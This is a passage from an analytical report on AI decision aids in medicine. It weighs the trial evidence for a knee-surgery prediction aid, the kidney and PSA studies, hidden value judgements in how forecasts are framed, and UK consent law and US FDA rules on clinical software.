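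Better choices are unlikely to explain the improvement in knee scores in 2025. Patients who received the whole aid gained 21 points more than the others, but only about 10 more in every 100 had surgery. If the extra operations explained the difference, each would have had to add about 210 points on a 100-point scale. Jayakumar and colleagues think the aid may have made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plans. That is possible, but a 21-point effect from one clinic visit needs to be confirmed elsewhere, especially since the 2021 trial found a gain of only about 5 points.

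Both trials took place at one university clinic, and the surgeons knew which patients had the full aid. In the 2025 trial, one of the two surgeons had helped to develop the aid, and the university had a royalty agreement with OM1. The main measure was the patient's account of the conversation with the surgeon, and a surgeon who believes in the aid may hold a better conversation when using it.

In both trials, the same patients received the preference questions and the predictions, so neither trial can show what the AI contributed. Zhou, Patten and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*, came closer to testing prediction alone. They gave 105 Australians a prediction of how likely a knee replacement was to improve their quality of life, and gave 106 others none. After six months, the prediction had not clearly changed how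 many people were willing to have surgery or how they rated their discussions with clinicians, but 11 people in the prediction group were unsure which treatment they wanted, compared with 27 in the other group. The prediction may have helped people decide, although this was one of several secondary results.

### Evidence on decision aids in general

Decision aids without AI have been studied for much longer. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of them in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The review covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants, according to Jordan (2024) in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the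 risks. People were also more likely to make choices that matched their values when the aid included an exercise to clarify those values. The review found no evidence that decision aids increase anxiety or regret.

This is good evidence for giving patients facts and asking what matters to them, and the result on values suggests that facts alone are not enough. But Jordan notes that no study measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. A trial might show that a woman who cared most about climbing stairs chose the treatment that fitted this goal, but not whether she could climb them more easily afterwards.

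The evidence on AI is much thinner. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 publications on AI in shared decision-making, found by a search up to March 2024. They include the 2021 knee trial, plans for trials that had not yet reported, interviews with patients, and the philosophical paper about Alice and her grandchild. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) points out that such publications are too different to combine into one estimate of effect.

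In *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids*, Hassan, Slight and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 studies of what patients and clinicians think of these tools. Patients often found them clear and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors and bias. A patient can find a tool useful and still choose badly, so these opinions cannot replace the missing trials. The 2026 paper also describes a review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values. Many of the programs in those studies predicted what patients would prefer, and few helped patients work it out for themselves.

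### Whether clinicians supply the missing values

If the software has no objective for ranking treatments, someone else has to supply one. The design assumes that the patient will say what matters or that the clinician will ask. But Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn reported that doctors overestimated how many breast cancer patients put living as long as possible first, and were even further off about keeping the breast. Doctors believed that 71% of patients would rate this a top priority, but only 7% did. Even with perfect forecasts, a surgeon who held that belief would recommend many lumpectomies for a reason the patients did not share. Similarly, a doctor in breast screening who sees only a probability can apply a personal threshold that the patient does not share.

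Asking patients would correct such errors, but clinicians do not always have the conversation in which they would find out. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, 183 people answered questions about what their clinicians had discussed with them:

- 8% said that nobody had discussed the reasons to have a knee replacement.
- 27% said that nobody had discussed the reasons not to have one.
- 46% said that nobody had presented treatment without surgery as something to consider seriously.

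These figures rely on patients' memories, and everyone in the trial had already tried other treatments, which may partly explain the last figure. The imbalance between reasons for and against surgery is harder to explain this way. A patient who never hears the case against an operation has little reason to mention the values that would count against it.

An accurate prediction does not necessarily prompt doctors and patients to discuss treatment either. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) studied 76 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. Such patients may have to choose between two kinds of dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. For half of them, doctors could use the patient's electronic record to open a forecast of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year.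 Over the following year, 39% of these patients and 40% of the others recalled discussing what to do if the kidney failed.

The forecasts were accurate, although only 10 kidneys failed during the study, but most doctors seldom looked at them. One doctor used the forecast for every patient, and the rest used it at no more than 30% of visits. They said that they lacked time, that the number had no immediate consequence, and that they had to open a separate tab to see it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, particularly since the researchers had expected only 10 to 15% of patients to have the conversation without the forecast. It does show that a hospital can install an accurate model without changing shared decision-making. Patients also reported that, on average, doctors led decisions slightly more than the patients wanted.

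Some doctors see themselves, rather than the patient, as the person who does the weighing. In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors about AI in mental health care. One family doctor described the clinician as "the critical processing node", who takes in the AI's information and then decides. Others saw AI as a tool for doctor and patient to use together. Some feared patients would defer too readily to a doctor's advice once AI supported it.

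Clinicians can also miss the software's errors. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, by Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, cites a study in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half missed at least one error, and 35 to 45% sent faulty drafts unchanged. A busy surgeon who has to check a forecast, explain it and draw out the patient's values may do none of these well.

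A better design would show the clinician the patient's values, so that nobody has to remember to ask. Stacey, Hawker and colleagues (2014) piloted this without AI in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty*, giving surgeons a report of each patient's preferences. The Texas aid does something similar, and both of its trials required patient and surgeon to review the report. That requirement may explain why the aid improved consultations while the kidney forecast did not.

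### Whether a prediction is neutral

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, recommends that AI remain neutral and not hide value judgements in how it ranks options. Leaving out the ranking removes the most obvious value judgement, but the knee aid still contains many others.

The report's forecasts cover only what happens after surgery. Suppose it gives a patient an 80% chance of meaningful improvement, and she subtracts 0.3 for the risks and recovery on a scale where improvement is worth 1. Surgery then scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. She should have the operation if exercise would give her a 30% chance of improving, but not if it would give her a 60% chance. The report omits her chance of improving with exercise, and without that comparison 80% looks impressive. The 2026 review recommends comparing options on the same outcomes, and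 Jayakumar and colleagues hope to add forecasts for treatment without surgery.

The developers also had to decide what counts as improvement. The model predicts whether a patient's knee score will rise by at least the smallest amount that researchers consider important, which the 2025 trial set at more than 15 points. A patient who gained 14 points would not count as improved, but might be delighted if they only wanted to sleep through the night. Someone who hoped to hike again might be disappointed with a gain of 20.

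The complication rate involves an even larger judgement, because it combines joint infection, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, sepsis, heart attack and death into one figure. This gives a death the same weight as a case of pneumonia, which is a small-scale example of a fixed objective. A patient who learns that her risk is 3% cannot tell how much of that is the risk of dying.

Even the preference questions make an assumption about treatment. Patients answer each one on a scale from surgery to treatment without surgery, so a strong wish for pain relief presumably counts towards surgery. That is sensible for a patient with a 90% chance of relief, but for one with a 35% chance, the same wish might be a reason to try something else, because she would probably still be in pain after going through the operation. A neutral question would ask how much pain relief matters to her, without linking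 her answer to a treatment until she had seen her forecast.

These choices may have affected what patients did. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference in surgery rates. But in the two trials combined, 41 of 170 patients with the whole aid had a knee replacement (24%), compared with 22 of 160 with education alone (14%), and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. This is a rough calculation from one clinic, and it does not show that the aid led anyone to have surgery. In the 2025 trial, 24 patients with the whole aid wanted the operation and 25 had it, while 19 with education alone wanted it and 15 had it, so part of the gap came from patients in the education group who wanted surgery but had not had it. Still, developers who predict the benefits of only one treatment should check whether more people choose it.

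The wording of the forecast also matters, as it did in the lung cancer experiment. If a patient has an 80% chance of improving, someone has to decide whether to print that figure first or the equivalent 20% chance of not improving.

Defenders of this design can fairly reply that every presentation of the facts involves such choices, and that a program that ranks treatments involves all of them plus a set of weights. A patient who reads a forecast about stiffness can ask whether she will be able to kneel, but she is less likely to ask what went into a ranking that seems to have answered her question already. Designers can also reduce the bias without new technology, for example by letting patients help choose the outcomes, listing death separately, and giving both the chance that each outcome will happen and the chance that it won't. Patients would still need someone to tell them when an outcome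 they care about is missing, because people seldom notice what a report leaves out.

### Patients who want a recommendation

Some patients would find a page of probabilities unhelpful and would prefer advice. In the Berlin study, 71 patients said how they wanted to choose a treatment for kidney failure:

| Preferred role | Patients |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 6 |
| Decide after seriously considering the doctor's opinion | 28 |
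| Share the decision with the doctor | 31 |
| Let the doctor decide after considering the patient's opinion | 6 |
| Leave the decision entirely to the doctor | 0 |

All but six therefore wanted the doctor's view to be considered, and everyone wanted a say in the decision. Software that makes no recommendation can meet these wishes only if the doctor is willing to make one.

In *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what a machine's recommendation adds. The participants were 367 men in Taiwan considering a PSA test, a blood test that can find prostate cancer early but also leads to the treatment of harmless cancers. All the men watched a video, talked to a member of staff and rated what mattered to them. Half then saw a message that began "Your most likely choice is" and named either accepting the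 test or reconsidering it. These men felt less conflict about the decision than the others, the equivalent of about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were much more satisfied with it.

That is about as large as the benefit from the information program in the DiAMOND trial, and here the men in both groups had already received the information. A recommendation can evidently reassure people, but that doesn't mean it improved their choices.

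The message may also have changed what some men chose. Of the men who saw it, 30% accepted the test, compared with 24% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who saw the message, 51% of the men the program predicted would accept did so, compared with 18% of those it predicted would decline. Comparing these figures with the 24% exaggerates the message's influence, because the program picked out men whose answers already suggested that they would accept.

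The program also only predicted preferences, using the stated choices of 507 earlier men, much as the patient preference predictor would for someone who cannot speak. It did not assess whether the test was a good idea, yet staff presented its output as a "second opinion". If the earlier men had misunderstood the risk of unnecessary treatment, patients would have received advice based on that mistake. A doctor who has listened to the patient can do better by saying which option seems to fit and why, so the patient can disagree with the reason.

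### What the law requires

Consent law gives clinicians a reason to ask about values even when the software does not prompt them to. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

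The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material in either of two situations:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

A well-designed report could list the risks that matter to most people, but it can cover the second situation only if somebody has found out what matters to this patient. A small chance of lasting stiffness might matter little to one person but be decisive for another who kneels to pray five times a day. The court also said that doctors do not meet the duty by bombarding patients with technical information, so handing over a page of percentages would not be enough.

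The duty concerns what doctors disclose and does not require them to rank treatments by the patient's values. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors may use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgement. If doctors come to rely on a program that ranks treatments by survival, they may gradually stop seeing its lowest-ranked options as reasonable, and patients may never hear of them.

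Di Palma and colleagues report that Italy's law on AI gives patients a right to know when AI is used in their care and leaves the decision with medical professionals. They argue that a general notice is not enough, and that clinicians should explain the AI's role whenever its output was a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise a treatment. They also argue that patients should be able to question the objective as well as the result.

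American regulation focuses on the software. A 2016 law exempts a program that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that a program could qualify if it offered a list of options, but not if it gave one specific recommendation. Under its revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

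The revised rule fits the distinction between preference-sensitive decisions and others. A program could recommend only repair for a broken hip, but knee osteoarthritis has several appropriate treatments, so the change would not cover a program that named just one. The exemption is for software used by professionals, so it does not apply to aids that patients use themselves.

Preferring a list of options to a single recommendation does little to prevent a fixed objective, however, because a program could satisfy that preference by ranking every reasonable cancer treatment by survival. The requirement that professionals can review the basis for the advice is more promising, because an oncologist cannot properly review a ranked list without knowing which outcomes the developer counted and how it weighted them.
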